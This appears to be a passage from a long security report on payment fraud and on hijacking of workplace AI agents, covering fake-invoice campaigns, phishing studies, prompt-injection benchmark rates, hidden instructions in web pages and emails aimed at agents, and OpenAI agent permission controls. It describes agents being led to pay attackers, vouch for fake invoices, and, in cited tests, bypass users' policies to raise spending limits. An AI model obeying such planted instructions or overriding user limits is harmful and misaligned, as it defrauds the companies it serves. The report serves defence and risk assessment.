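Secrets that belong to outsiders take longest to replace. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August and notified its affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the intruders had copied the data. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that most of the affected companies searched their stolen tickets and warned the customers whose secrets they found, but that it was too early to know whether they had acted quickly enough. A customer that had kept a list of every key it sent to a supplier could have replaced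 those keys as soon as the first reports appeared, without waiting to be notified.

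## The August 2026 fake-invoice campaign: how payment requests succeed or are stopped

An attacker who finds no working password can still ask an employee to pay. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, criminals sent more than a million emails asking for payment, all from outside the companies they targeted. Microsoft detected the campaign and published an account of it, which contains no indication that the criminals could read a target's mail. The emails therefore show what a fraudulent request looks like without a hijacked agent.

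### What the August emails relied on

Each email appeared to come from the chief executive or another senior executive of the recipient's company. It asked the accounts department to pay nearly $50,000 through ACH, an American network for transfers between banks. A detailed invoice for a year's subscription to ServiceNow, a business software company, appeared below the executive's signature, followed by a short exchange in which the executive and ServiceNow's president seemed to discuss the purchase. The criminals had invented all of it, and Microsoft found no sign of a break-in at ServiceNow or the other companies they impersonated.

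The story and the invoice number stayed largely the same across targets, while the names of the company and its executive, which anyone can look up, changed. The criminals probably did not know whether a target used ServiceNow, who approved its invoices or whether the executive was travelling that week, but they could make up for this by sending many emails. At an invented rate of one payment per 100,000 emails, a million emails would have brought in about $500,000. Microsoft does not report how many emails reached an inbox or whether anyone paid.

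Microsoft also found long explanatory comments in the emails' code, which language models often write, but says such signs do not establish how much AI contributed. The emails still contained errors, such as the subject line "ACH Parment".

The email invited recipients to ask for a PDF of the invoice, and replies went to a domain the criminals had registered on 31 July. The criminals could therefore correspond only with people who pressed "reply". An employee who started a new email to the executive's usual address would have reached the real executive.

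### Which checks stop working inside the company

Email authentication lets a mail system verify which domain sent a message. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send mail for it, and DKIM adds a cryptographic signature. DMARC then checks whether the domain they confirm matches the one in the visible sender address. Together they can stop an outsider from sending mail as the company's domain.

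The August criminals did not need to do that. They sent from addresses at unrelated domains and put the executive's name in the display name, which many mail apps show more prominently than the address. Such a message can pass authentication if the unrelated domain really sent it. The filter or the reader then has to notice that the address is not the executive's.

| Check | Outside sender, as in August | Colleague's real account |
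|---|---|---|
| Email authentication | Stops forgery of the company's own domain, but can pass mail from other domains | Passes |
| Display name against address | Shows an executive's name on a stranger's address | They match |
| Reply address | Shows that replies go to another domain | Replies go to the real mailbox, which the attacker may be reading |
| Age and spelling of domains | Reveals a ServiceNow lookalike registered days earlier | The domain is the company's own |
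| Earlier messages in the thread | Lack the headers and layout of real forwarded mail | Can be genuine |
| New email to the supposed sender | Reaches the real person | May reach the attacker too |
| Matching the invoice to an order | Finds no order for an invented purchase | Finds a real order if the attacker chose a real invoice |
| Removal after delivery | Can remove many copies once the filter recognises the campaign | Depends on someone reporting a single message |

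Messages from an agent that can send mail belong in the right-hand column. A read-only agent leaves the attacker in the middle column, but a stolen invoice would still get the request past the search for an order.

### Hijacked accounts in 2018

Losing those checks matters more if employees also trust internal messages. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) is the largest study of the question, though it is now old. Lateral phishing means sending phishing emails from a hijacked work account. The researchers, some of whom worked at Barracuda, examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. They found 1,902 lateral phishing emails from 154 accounts. Of the 69 organisations they had picked at random, 10 had at least one case within those seven months.

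At least 17 of the 154 accounts (11%) led to the takeover of another account at the same organisation. These successful attackers took over a median of one new account for every 542 colleagues they wrote to, and the best of them took over one for every 26. The 154 accounts led to 23 new takeovers, or about 0.15 each, so most chains of takeovers would have ended quickly.

The true rates were probably higher, because the researchers counted a takeover only if the hijacked account went on to send related phishing emails. They would have missed an account that the attacker used only to read invoices, for example.

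Most of the attackers made little use of the mailboxes they had entered. Only 7% of the incidents had content specific to the recipient or the organisation, and most of the rest used a stock story about a shared document or a problem with an account. Ho and colleagues suggest that generic messages may have been profitable enough for the effort. An AI assistant that can find a live conversation in seconds makes it easier to tailor a message, so the 2018 success rates may be a poor guide to what attackers can achieve now.

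The study has little information about payments. Users reported 40 emails, from 12 accounts, that contained either a fake wire transfer or a malicious attachment, and the researchers do not separate the two. Their detector looked for links and considered the number of recipients, so it was not built to find a single carefully written request to a finance manager.

### Later tests of trust in colleagues

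In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) worked with the security staff of a large public university, who sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees, including student workers. The emails bypassed the university's filters, as if sent from internal accounts. Each of the three scenarios had one version written by a communications professional and one by GPT-4.

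| Apparent sender | Subject | Clicked the link | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own supervisor | Professional development | 21.5% | 10.9% |
| A university address | Glasses for a solar eclipse | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| An employee the recipient did not know | A job offer | 4.7% | 1.1% |

In the supervisor scenario, whether a person or GPT-4 wrote the email made no significant difference. This suggests that a known sender matters more than polished writing, but the email's subject changed along with the sender, and job offers are a familiar scam. The test had no version sent from an outside address, so it cannot show how much the internal address added.

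Only 34 of the 463 people who entered data answered the questionnaire about their reasons. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, they averaged 4.77 for the statement that the internal address had influenced their trust, and 3.43 for a similar statement about urgency. Some had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day. This was a coincidence, but an attacker who can read the supervisor's mail and calendar could time a message to follow such a discussion.

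An attacker with a map of the organisation would know whom each supervisor manages. At the 10.9% rate, a message to ten direct reports would have about a 68% chance of getting data from at least one of them, if they decided independently. At the 1.1% rate for unknown colleagues, the chance would be about 10%. Working in finance gave no visible protection. Of the university's 202 finance staff, 11 (5.4%) entered data, compared with 5.1% of all employees.

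*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), a European study, found a much smaller effect. It followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies with the same owner, who received over 13,000 simulated phishing emails during 2024. About 5.1% of the emails led to an unsafe action, such as clicking a link or opening an attachment. The rate was slightly higher when the sender appeared to be internal. This difference was statistically significant, but the correlation was only 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Signs of authority and urgency had no measurable effect.

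The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tóth and colleagues imitated internal senders with a spoofed domain, which an attentive employee could spot, and most of their internal emails were notices about subjects such as tax, holidays or company merchandise. They also labelled most of their templates as authoritative, which left few others to compare them with. Bethany and colleagues used the name of someone the recipient worked for, as an attacker controlling that person's agent could. Mandatory training roughly halved the unsafe actions in the European study, from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% at the end of the year.

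The 10.9% figure is not an estimate of how often a finance team would pay, because nobody in these studies was asked to approve a payment in the company's finance system. A payment usually involves more people and more time to think than clicking a link, which takes a second and seems harmless.

### Requests in Slack and Teams

An agent with access to chat can make the same request there. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2026 that its alerts about malicious activity linked to workplace chat and similar tools had more than quadrupled in 12 months. It argues that a request that would look suspicious in an email can seem routine in chat, and that attackers can adjust their story as the victim replies. Many employees have learned to check who sent an email but don't have a similar habit for chat.

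The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it consists of individual cases. Unit 42 gives no success rates, and the number of alerts could also have grown because it had more customers or better detection. Several of its cases involve outsiders who posed as someone trustworthy. In March 2026, for example, an attacker built a convincing Slack workspace for a real company, with channels and old messages, to deceive the lead maintainer of Axios, a widely used piece of open-source software. The conversation moved to a staged Teams meeting, where the maintainer agreed to install malicious software.

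An attacker with a colleague's real account would not need to build any of this, since the channels and message history already exist. Unit 42 advises employees to confirm risky requests by another route, such as a known phone number or a ticketing system. If the hijacked agent also has a connector to the ticketing system, only the phone is outside the attacker's reach.

### The request and the new bank details

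How much an attacker can do through other people depends on how those people respond. Suppose an attacker has hijacked the finance director's agent, which can read and send his mail. The attacker wants the accounts clerk to pay a supplier's genuine invoice into a new account.

A forged message can start the payment process, give the clerk a reason to hurry and ask her to keep quiet. *The Rising Tide of AI-Enabled Social Engineering Scams*, a guide from the law firm Skadden by Junck, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, describes fraudsters who ask staff to sign a confidentiality agreement about a supposed merger, which stops them from consulting anyone. The guide also says that employees hesitate to question an instruction from a superior. But unless the agent has its own connection to the finance system, a person has to enter the payment.

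If the clerk writes back to ask whether the request is real, the outcome depends on how the attacker controls the agent. If hidden instructions made it send one message and the attacker has no further access, her question goes to the real director, who can expose the fraud. An attacker who can read the mailbox and send from it can reassure her. In Ho and colleagues' data, 107 of the hijacked accounts received at least one reply, and in 27 of them the attacker wrote back to vouch for the phishing email. Writing these answers by hand takes time, which may be why attackers didn't do it in the other three quarters of accounts, but an agent could draft one for everyone who questions the request.

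Changing the bank details turns a genuine payment into a theft. A message can persuade the clerk to edit the supplier's record, and if nobody notices, payments for later invoices will go to the same false account. The request may also come from the supplier's side. Today's Conveyancer, a British news site for property lawyers, describes criminals who intercept emails or break into an account, then pose as a client's solicitor and announce new bank details.

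A company can make this step harder by having one person change supplier records and another enter payments. It can also notify the supplier of every change, using the contact details it had before the change. The attacker may see the notice in the company's outgoing mail but cannot stop the supplier from reading it without also controlling the supplier's mailbox.

### The call-back

The clerk can telephone the supplier before using the new account. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells companies never to change a payment without checking with the intended recipient. The clerk has to take the phone number from a record that existed before the request, because a forged message can include a number that the attacker will answer.

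If the clerk dials the supplier's number on file herself, she should reach the supplier, because a message cannot redirect a call to the real number. Voice cloning is more useful when the attacker makes the call. Reading the clerk's mail doesn't help the attacker much, though it can reveal that she plans to call, and the attacker can then send an excuse first, such as a claim that the supplier's office is closed.

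The call can still miss the fraud if the clerk asks only whether an invoice is due, because the supplier will truthfully say yes. In Barracuda's $247,500 simulation, for example, the payment was real and only the account was false. The clerk therefore has to read out the new account number. Calling the finance director is a weaker check, since he may remember the invoice but is unlikely to know the supplier's bank details.

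The number on file also needs protection. If the company keeps supplier contacts in a shared spreadsheet and the hijacked agent can edit documents, the attacker could replace the number before sending the request. The company can avoid this by storing the numbers in the finance system, where the agent's connectors can't reach them.

Junck and colleagues recommend verifying emailed requests through an independent channel, such as a secure messaging platform or a call to a known number. Either check would stop a fraudster who controls only an email account. But one agent can have access to Outlook, Slack and Teams, as Zenity's forged agent did when the researchers tested its $242,500 request. An attacker who controls such an agent could send the request by email and then confirm it in Teams.

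### The second approver and the payee's name

Junck and colleagues also recommend that more than one person approve each wire transfer. An attacker can forge a message that urges the second approver to hurry or says the director has already agreed, but can't use that message to log in to the payment system as the second approver. Some companies accept an emailed "approved" instead of a login, so an attacker who controls the approver's agent can send the approval.

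The value of a second approver depends on what they look at. Suppose each of two people would wrongly approve one false request in five. If they judge independently, both will approve one in 25. If the second person just relies on the first, both will approve one in five. They are also likely to make the same mistake if they both read the same forged email and the same genuine invoice. The second approver should therefore see a note of the call-back, with the number the clerk dialled and the account details the supplier confirmed.

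Reading the replies helps the attacker here too. They can see which approver asks questions and wait until that person is on holiday, or tell each approver that the other is satisfied.

In a payee-name check, which British banks call Confirmation of Payee, the bank compares the name the clerk enters with the name on the receiving account. A forged message cannot alter the bank's records, so an account in a stranger's name should produce a warning. The attacker can prepare for this by writing that the supplier now collects payment through another company. If the clerk enters that company's name, the check will pass. If she emails the director about a mismatch, the attacker can answer her.

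British figures suggest that the banks' defences as a whole have helped. Today's Conveyancer reports that invoice and mandate scams, in which someone trying to pay a real creditor pays a criminal instead, fell from 4,721 cases in 2020 to 2,305 in 2025. The 2025 cases cost £41.3 million. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, credits the industry's continued investment in prevention, though it has an interest in saying so. The totals do not show how much the name check contributed. Payment Expert (2026), a trade news site, reports that these scams, together with chief-executive fraud and other impersonation, made up more than half of authorised payment fraud losses in 2020 but now make up under a quarter. That share shrank partly because investment and purchase scams grew.

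### Release and recall

Once the company releases the payment, only its bank can stop the money from leaving. Junck and colleagues suggest agreeing with the bank that large transfers, or transfers to certain countries or accounts, will trigger a further check and a notice to several people. A forged email to the clerk does not cancel that arrangement. But if the notice goes only to the finance director's mailbox, the attacker will read it first and may be able to confirm the payment.

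After the payment is released, the attacker gains most by delaying discovery. The supplier will eventually ask why the invoice is unpaid. If that question goes to the hijacked mailbox, the attacker can promise payment next week and gain more time to move the stolen money. Staff who suspect fraud should plan the recall by phone, because an attacker who reads their mail will learn that they have noticed.

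To try to recall a payment, the company asks its bank to reverse the transfer and supplies the indemnity documents the bank requires. In the United States, it should also file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), including the full transaction details. The FBI's recovery team can then ask the receiving bank to freeze the account. If the money has moved to a second account, the team can try to freeze that one too.

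The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the results of this process for 2025.

| Transfers | Cases | Money sent | Money frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the US | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| To other countries | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

These rates cover all kinds of fraud, including fake technical support and stolen bank accounts. They also include only the cases that met the recovery team's criteria and that it took up. Even if all 3,900 cases had been business email compromise, they would equal less than 16% of that year's complaints about it. Freezing money doesn't return it to the victim, either. A finance team therefore can't count on recovering 58% of the money it sends to a criminal. A company that notices after a month will probably do much worse than one that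 calls its bank within the hour.

### What the FBI's totals leave out

The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with reported losses of $3.05 billion. Only investment fraud cost more. The average loss was about $123,000, roughly two and a half times the amount requested in the August emails, although a few very large thefts can greatly raise an average. Among complainants aged 60 or over, losses from this fraud rose from $385 million in 2024 to $568 million in 2025, while the comparable British scams were declining.

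The totals include only what victims reported. A company may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and one that catches a false request by calling back to check it has no loss to report. AFP (2026), an American association of finance professionals, found in its yearly survey that more than three quarters of organisations had experienced attempted or actual payment fraud, and that business email compromise was the most common threat. Because the survey counts attempts as well as losses, it doesn't show how often companies pay.

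The FBI's definition also combines attacks that call for different defences. It covers fraudsters who deceive their way in, those who break into an account, and fraud by phone or in online meetings. Both the August campaign and a request from a hijacked mailbox would fall under it. The published totals do not show how many payments followed a message from a colleague's real account.

They are even less informative about agents. In 2025, 135 of the complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million, or about 1% of the total. This count includes any complaint that refers to AI in some way, such as a cloned voice or an email that the victim thought a chatbot had written. Most victims cannot know how a fraudster wrote a message. Each complaint also has only one crime type, so a theft that began with a hijacked agent could appear as business email compromise,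 a data breach or phishing.

The FBI's published figures do not show whether an agent sent the payment request or found the invoice behind it, or how many victims had an agent connected to their mail. To the clerk who paid, a message from the director's hijacked agent looks the same as one an intruder typed in the director's mailbox. The company could tell them apart only by comparing the time of the message with the agent's logs.

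## FrontierBreach: how often agents are hijacked in tests, and what has been seen in attacks

Fraud statistics don't show how often criminals hijack workplace agents, so the available rates come from tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark published in November 2026, measures how often 22 AI models carry out an attacker's instructions while doing office work. The rates range from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits when companies worry about their agents.

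### How the benchmark works

The tasks come from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional work. In one, the agent has to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. PromptArmor adds an attack to each task, modelled on real attacks its researchers have discovered. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and making unauthorised changes to systems. The agent encounters the attack while working on its assigned task, as the accounts clerk's agent would if a supplier's email contained hidden instructions.

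PromptArmor ran each case five times, with every model set to medium reasoning effort. Each published rate is a whole number divided by 210, which fits 42 cases with five runs each. PromptArmor checked for success using what it calls "deterministic verification", which normally means that a program looks for a fixed result, such as a file reaching the attacker, instead of a second model judging whether the attack worked.

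| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% margin | Successful runs out of 210 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 | 21 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 | 70 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 | 105 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 | 192 |

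The 21 models other than Gemini 4 Carbon had an average hijack rate of 34.9%. A developer's newer models usually did better than its older ones. Grok 4.7, for example, had a rate of 33.3%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, which had a rate of 31.4%, so a company can't assume an upgrade will make its agent safer.

Small differences in the table mean little. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are only five runs apart, and their margins overlap. The margins probably understate the uncertainty, because they are about as wide as they would be if all 210 runs were independent, and the five runs of each case are likely to turn out alike. If they always did, there would be only 42 independent observations, and the margin for Claude Fable 5.2 would be about ±9 points. Even then, Grok 4.5 would clearly be far easier to hijack than the models at the top.

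### Why 10% is not the chance of a breach

When PromptArmor put one of its attacks in front of Claude Fable 5.2, the attack reached its goal one time in ten. A company's risk also depends on how many such attacks it receives, whether its agent reads them and what the agent can do.

Suppose a quarter of an attacker's emails get past the company's filter and are read by the agent. One in ten of those hijacks the agent, and an approval gate stops half of the hijacks. The chance that any one email succeeds is 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.5, or 1.25%. Apart from the 10%, these figures are invented, but they show how two companies using the same model could face very different risks.

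The 10% figure may be wrong for a particular company. PromptArmor advertises that its attacks have the highest success rates on leading models, so a criminal using cruder attacks would probably succeed less often, though an attacker who studied one company's agent closely might succeed more often.

A benchmark's rate also depends heavily on which attacks it counts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the report on a 2025 public competition, describes 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, of which just over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. The researchers then used this data to build a benchmark on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The competition's rate is lower because it includes every failed idea the contestants tried, while the benchmark tests agents against an attacker who already knows what works.

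A single rate can also hide how far the failed attacks got. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) followed a secret marker through 764 runs with five models, recording whether the model saw it, kept it, passed it on and finally acted on it. A test that checks only the final action may count an agent as safe even if it passes an attacker's instruction to a second agent, which might still obey it.

The AI companies' own figures are hard to compare for similar reasons. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.8 covers four kinds of agent use and includes repeated attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gives a single score for known attacks on connectors, and Google published no hijacking results for Gemini 3 models.

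### Government tests since January 2025

Tests that use known attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed this in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings that includes an office, a Slack workspace and a bank.

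The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the simulated office. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model and tested them on tasks they had not used during development. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about a company's systems.

CAISI added tasks that resemble the harms in Zenity Labs' AgentForger tests. In one, the hijacked agent had to send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger. In another, it had to email everyone the user was due to meet, addressing each person by name and including a link to supposed meeting notes. CAISI reports that it could often get the agent to carry out tasks like these.

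Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five tasks, but the rate varied widely between them. The agent ran a malicious program more often than that, but rarely completed a large theft of files, which required emailing the files out, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand. An average can therefore overstate the chance of the most damaging outcome and understate the chance of a simpler one.

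The model in those tests dates from October 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 newer models. They hijacked every model at least once, and some far more often than others. CAISI had also found that DeepSeek's models were easier to trick into sending phishing emails and leaking login details than leading American models were.

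*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences added to models. Their creators had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

An attacker can send a second email if the first one fails. The formula for the forged agent's repeated runs, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, shows how much this would help if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures that allow a comparison with this formula. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. For ten attempts the formula gives

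1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 0.38.

| Attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100, probably because some attacks have a good chance of working on every attempt and others have almost none. CAISI saw something similar when it tried each of its five tasks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but if every attempt had an independent 57% chance, each task would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. The average would be exactly 80% if four tasks succeeded at least once and the fifth never did.

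The same uncertainty applies to Gemini 4 Carbon's five successful runs in FrontierBreach, because the published rate is the same however they were spread across cases. All five could belong to one case, and repeating the other 41 attacks might then achieve nothing. If they were instead five different cases that each worked once, repeated attempts would help an attacker.

Rewording an attack doesn't necessarily make it a different attack. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over. He also reports that agents became easier to hijack after training on more of these attacks.

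The formula can also give too low a figure, because it doesn't account for the attacker learning from failed attempts. An attacker who changes approach after each failure may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, as the jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests suggests. Someone emailing the clerk may not find out why an attack failed, but can practise beforehand on their own agent.

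Attackers can also benefit from practising on a different model from the one they target. Gray Swan tested attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on the other 12 models in the competition. They worked 44–81% of the time, while attacks that had succeeded against weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. An attacker may therefore have tested an attack hundreds of times before first emailing it to a company.

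### Hidden instructions on the web

Criminals have started to use indirect prompt injection, but there is much less evidence of actual harm than of successful attacks in tests. Google searched an archive of the public web for hidden instructions to AI systems. Most were harmless or self-serving, such as pranks and attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. A few pages had instructions to steal data or delete files, and most of these were crude. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search of web pages can't show what criminals send by email.

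Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes a more deliberate attempt to make money. A website posed as software documentation. Hidden text told any AI agent working on a programming task that it had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, and the payment went to the attacker. The site also tried to sell the fake licence to human programmers.

Zscaler, which sells cloud security, built an agent with a payment tool and tested it with 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Meta's Llama. No real money was at risk, and Zscaler had set no spending limit. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the site, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams. Zscaler therefore has no confirmed case of an agent paying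 this attacker.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, a later AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the campaign caused financial losses, but Zscaler's findings don't support that.

A spending limit gives little protection against a hijacked agent if the agent can change the limit. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that in tests by Cornell Tech and Yale, nine out of ten leading models bypassed the user's policies to raise spending limits.

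Companies, as well as criminals, give instructions to other people's agents. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud business sent agents prompts asking for data from the computers they ran on, to curb abuse of its services. The company says it will stop.

### Invoice fraud aimed at email agents

The known attempt most similar to the attacks Zenity Labs and Barracuda simulated came on 22 October 2026. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails that the email security company Sublime Security observed that day. They went mainly to financial controllers and appeared to come from the recipient's chief executive or a co-founder. Each contained an invoice for about $88,000, an invented conversation and a discount that was about to expire.

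To a human reader, the October emails looked much like the August campaign, but they also contained invisible instructions for an AI agent reading the mailbox. An agent that obeyed such instructions might describe the invoice as genuine or, with the right permissions, help to process it. The emails are good evidence that criminals are now trying to reach finance staff's agents, but they are not evidence that any agent obeyed or that anyone paid.

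### Whether anyone has combined the steps

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of attackers using a hijacked workplace agent to map an organisation, search for credentials and commit wire fraud in the same attack. Zenity Labs tested all three with its forged agent in a demonstration, but reported no payment. The Drift intruders and EvilTokens customers took similar steps without hijacking a workplace agent.

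The strongest recent evidence of actual payments comes from India. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a warning from India's computer emergency team, CERT-In. Attackers changed business records or approval relationships, then let the companies' normal payment processes send the money. In one campaign, CERT-In says, AI tools cut the time between break-in and final impact from days to a few hours. But the attackers brought these tools themselves, and they reportedly got in through unpatched software and badly configured servers. CERT-In has not disclosed how much money the attackers took.

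SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026) reports that US prosecutors accuse three people of stealing about $129 million by using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers, often to companies' accounting departments. No agent hijacking was reported. If the charges are true, criminals can already steal very large sums by deceiving people with AI, so they may have little reason to attempt the harder task of hijacking an agent.

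The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. A company that discovers a fraudulent payment may blame a stolen password and never check its agent. To confirm a hijack, an investigator would need the email or document that contained the instructions, a log showing that the agent read it and then searched or sent messages, and a record of a payment that resulted from those actions. Few companies are likely to have kept all three.

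## Workspace Agents' controls: permissions, approvals and checks outside the model

All 22 models in FrontierBreach carried out at least some of the attacks, so a company also needs limits that still apply when a model follows the wrong instructions. OpenAI's Workspace Agents offer several, which the table describes as OpenAI documented them between April and November 2026.

| Control | Who sets it | What it reduces | What it costs | How it can fail |
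|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to build agents | Administrator | Forged agents | Staff have to ask someone else for an agent | Another role still grants the right |
| Enabled apps and actions | Administrator | Direct reach | People send or file the agent's work themselves | A connector gains new actions |
| Excluded sites, drives, teams and labels | Administrator | Direct reach, and credentials in the excluded content | The agent misses relevant documents | Someone stores or labels a document wrongly |
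| Service account | Builder | Direct reach of a shared agent | Someone has to manage the account | The account has access to too much |
| Limits on recipients and other values | Mostly the builder | Where data and messages can go | Each new recipient needs a rule change | A harmful message goes to a permitted address |
| Approval of writes | Builder | Messages and changes | Someone has to be there to answer | That person approves without checking |
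| Logs | Administrator | Time until discovery | Staff have to review them | The harm comes before the alert |

The builder's settings can limit the damage from an agent that a colleague set up carefully and an outsider later hijacked, but not from a forged agent, because the attacker is its builder.

### Who may build and edit agents

Administrators can grant separate permissions to run agents, build them, publish them in the company's directory, and publish agents that use the builder's own account or a shared one. OpenAI added role-based control over publishing on 28 May 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

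The right to build is the permission that matters for forged agents, because an attacker can keep the agent private and avoid a ban on publishing. But if the company withholds the right to build from most staff, the accounts clerk can't set up her own weekly summary and has to ask a colleague who can.

OpenAI has changed how roles combine. Since 13 August, a person with several roles keeps an eligible permission if any of those roles grants it, even if another role sets it to "Off". An administrator who turns off such a permission for the finance role should therefore check whether the clerk's other roles grant it.

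Between mid-June and late October, OpenAI also added shared editing, which lets an agent's owner give colleagues, or a whole group, the right to change the agent and publish new versions. Anyone who later joins the group gets the same right. Editors can configure the agent's apps, and approvals are not on OpenAI's list of owner-only settings. An attacker who takes over one editor's account could therefore alter an agent that many colleagues already trust. Two things limit the damage: only the owner can add or update an agent's apps while it is active in Slack, and an earlier version can be republished after tampering.

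These permissions may not cover OpenAI's newer products. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Enterprise/EDU Updates & Release Notes*, which collects OpenAI's announcements, lists personal agents called "dots" that keep working between conversations. The dots were due to become available on 18 November unless an administrator opted out.

### Apps, actions and content

New apps are generally off by default in Enterprise workspaces and on by default in Business ones, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, a help page from November 2026. For many apps, administrators can enable individual read and write actions.

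How much a company loses by turning off writes depends on the agent's job. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that prepares sales meetings can show its briefing in ChatGPT if the company restricts writes. The clerk's weekly summary would work the same way, but an agent meant to answer suppliers could only draft replies for her to send.

OpenAI's documents are not quite consistent about who decides which actions an agent can use. The April security overview says administrators control this for the whole workspace and builders choose within those limits. The November page says the builder's settings determine which actions an agent can use. Both could be true, but a company that relies on the administrator's setting should test it by turning off an action and asking an agent to use it.

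Since 16 October, Enterprise administrators have also been able to limit the content that some apps return, where OpenAI has enabled the feature:

- For Google Drive, they can allow or block whole shared drives and each person's My Drive, but not single folders or files.
- For SharePoint, they can allow or block sites and exclude documents with chosen sensitivity labels.
- For Microsoft Teams, they can allow or block teams. This does not cover one-to-one, group or meeting chats.
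- For Outlook, they can exclude emails with chosen labels, but the setting does not check labels inside attachments.

Blocking the human resources site in SharePoint would keep an agent from reaching the pay export in Zenity Labs' test, even if the company had shared the file too widely. The page describes no similar limit for Slack, where the same agent found a database password. Labels also protect only what someone has labelled, and few people would think to label an email in which a colleague mentions a password.

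An empty list has different effects in different apps. An empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive, but clearing the lists for Teams removes the restriction. OpenAI advises administrators to test one permitted and one restricted item after each change.

Microsoft, Google and Slack have narrow permissions of their own. Microsoft's Sites.Selected permission gives an app access only to the SharePoint sites that an administrator names. Google's drive.file scope covers only files that a person creates with the app or chooses to open in it. A Slack bot normally reads only the channels it has joined, whereas an app acting for an employee can read what the employee can. These limits hold even if someone steals the app's token. But a customer can use them only if the connector's developer has built it to work with the narrower permission. An agent with drive.file also can't search the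 company's files for a document nobody has picked.

The builder of a shared agent can get a similar effect with a service account. If that account can open only the suppliers' inbox, a hijacker can reach only that inbox, not the clerk's whole mailbox.

### Connectors that change after approval

A connector may change after an administrator has reviewed it. PromptArmor's study *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, which Antipov reported on 21 July 2026, tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June. In that time, 931 of them (37%) changed in some way.

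The 37% includes connectors whose developers only rewrote a tool's description or changed what information a tool asks for, so it isn't the share whose permissions changed. The study counted 86 new permission scopes, and 21 connectors that had been read-only, less than 1% of the total, gained tools that could write. The new scopes seem to come mostly from three connectors. Slack went from 1 scope to 34, Dropbox went from 0 to 8, and Brex, a corporate card company, added 16. If PromptArmor counted all of these the same way, the three account for 57 of the 86.

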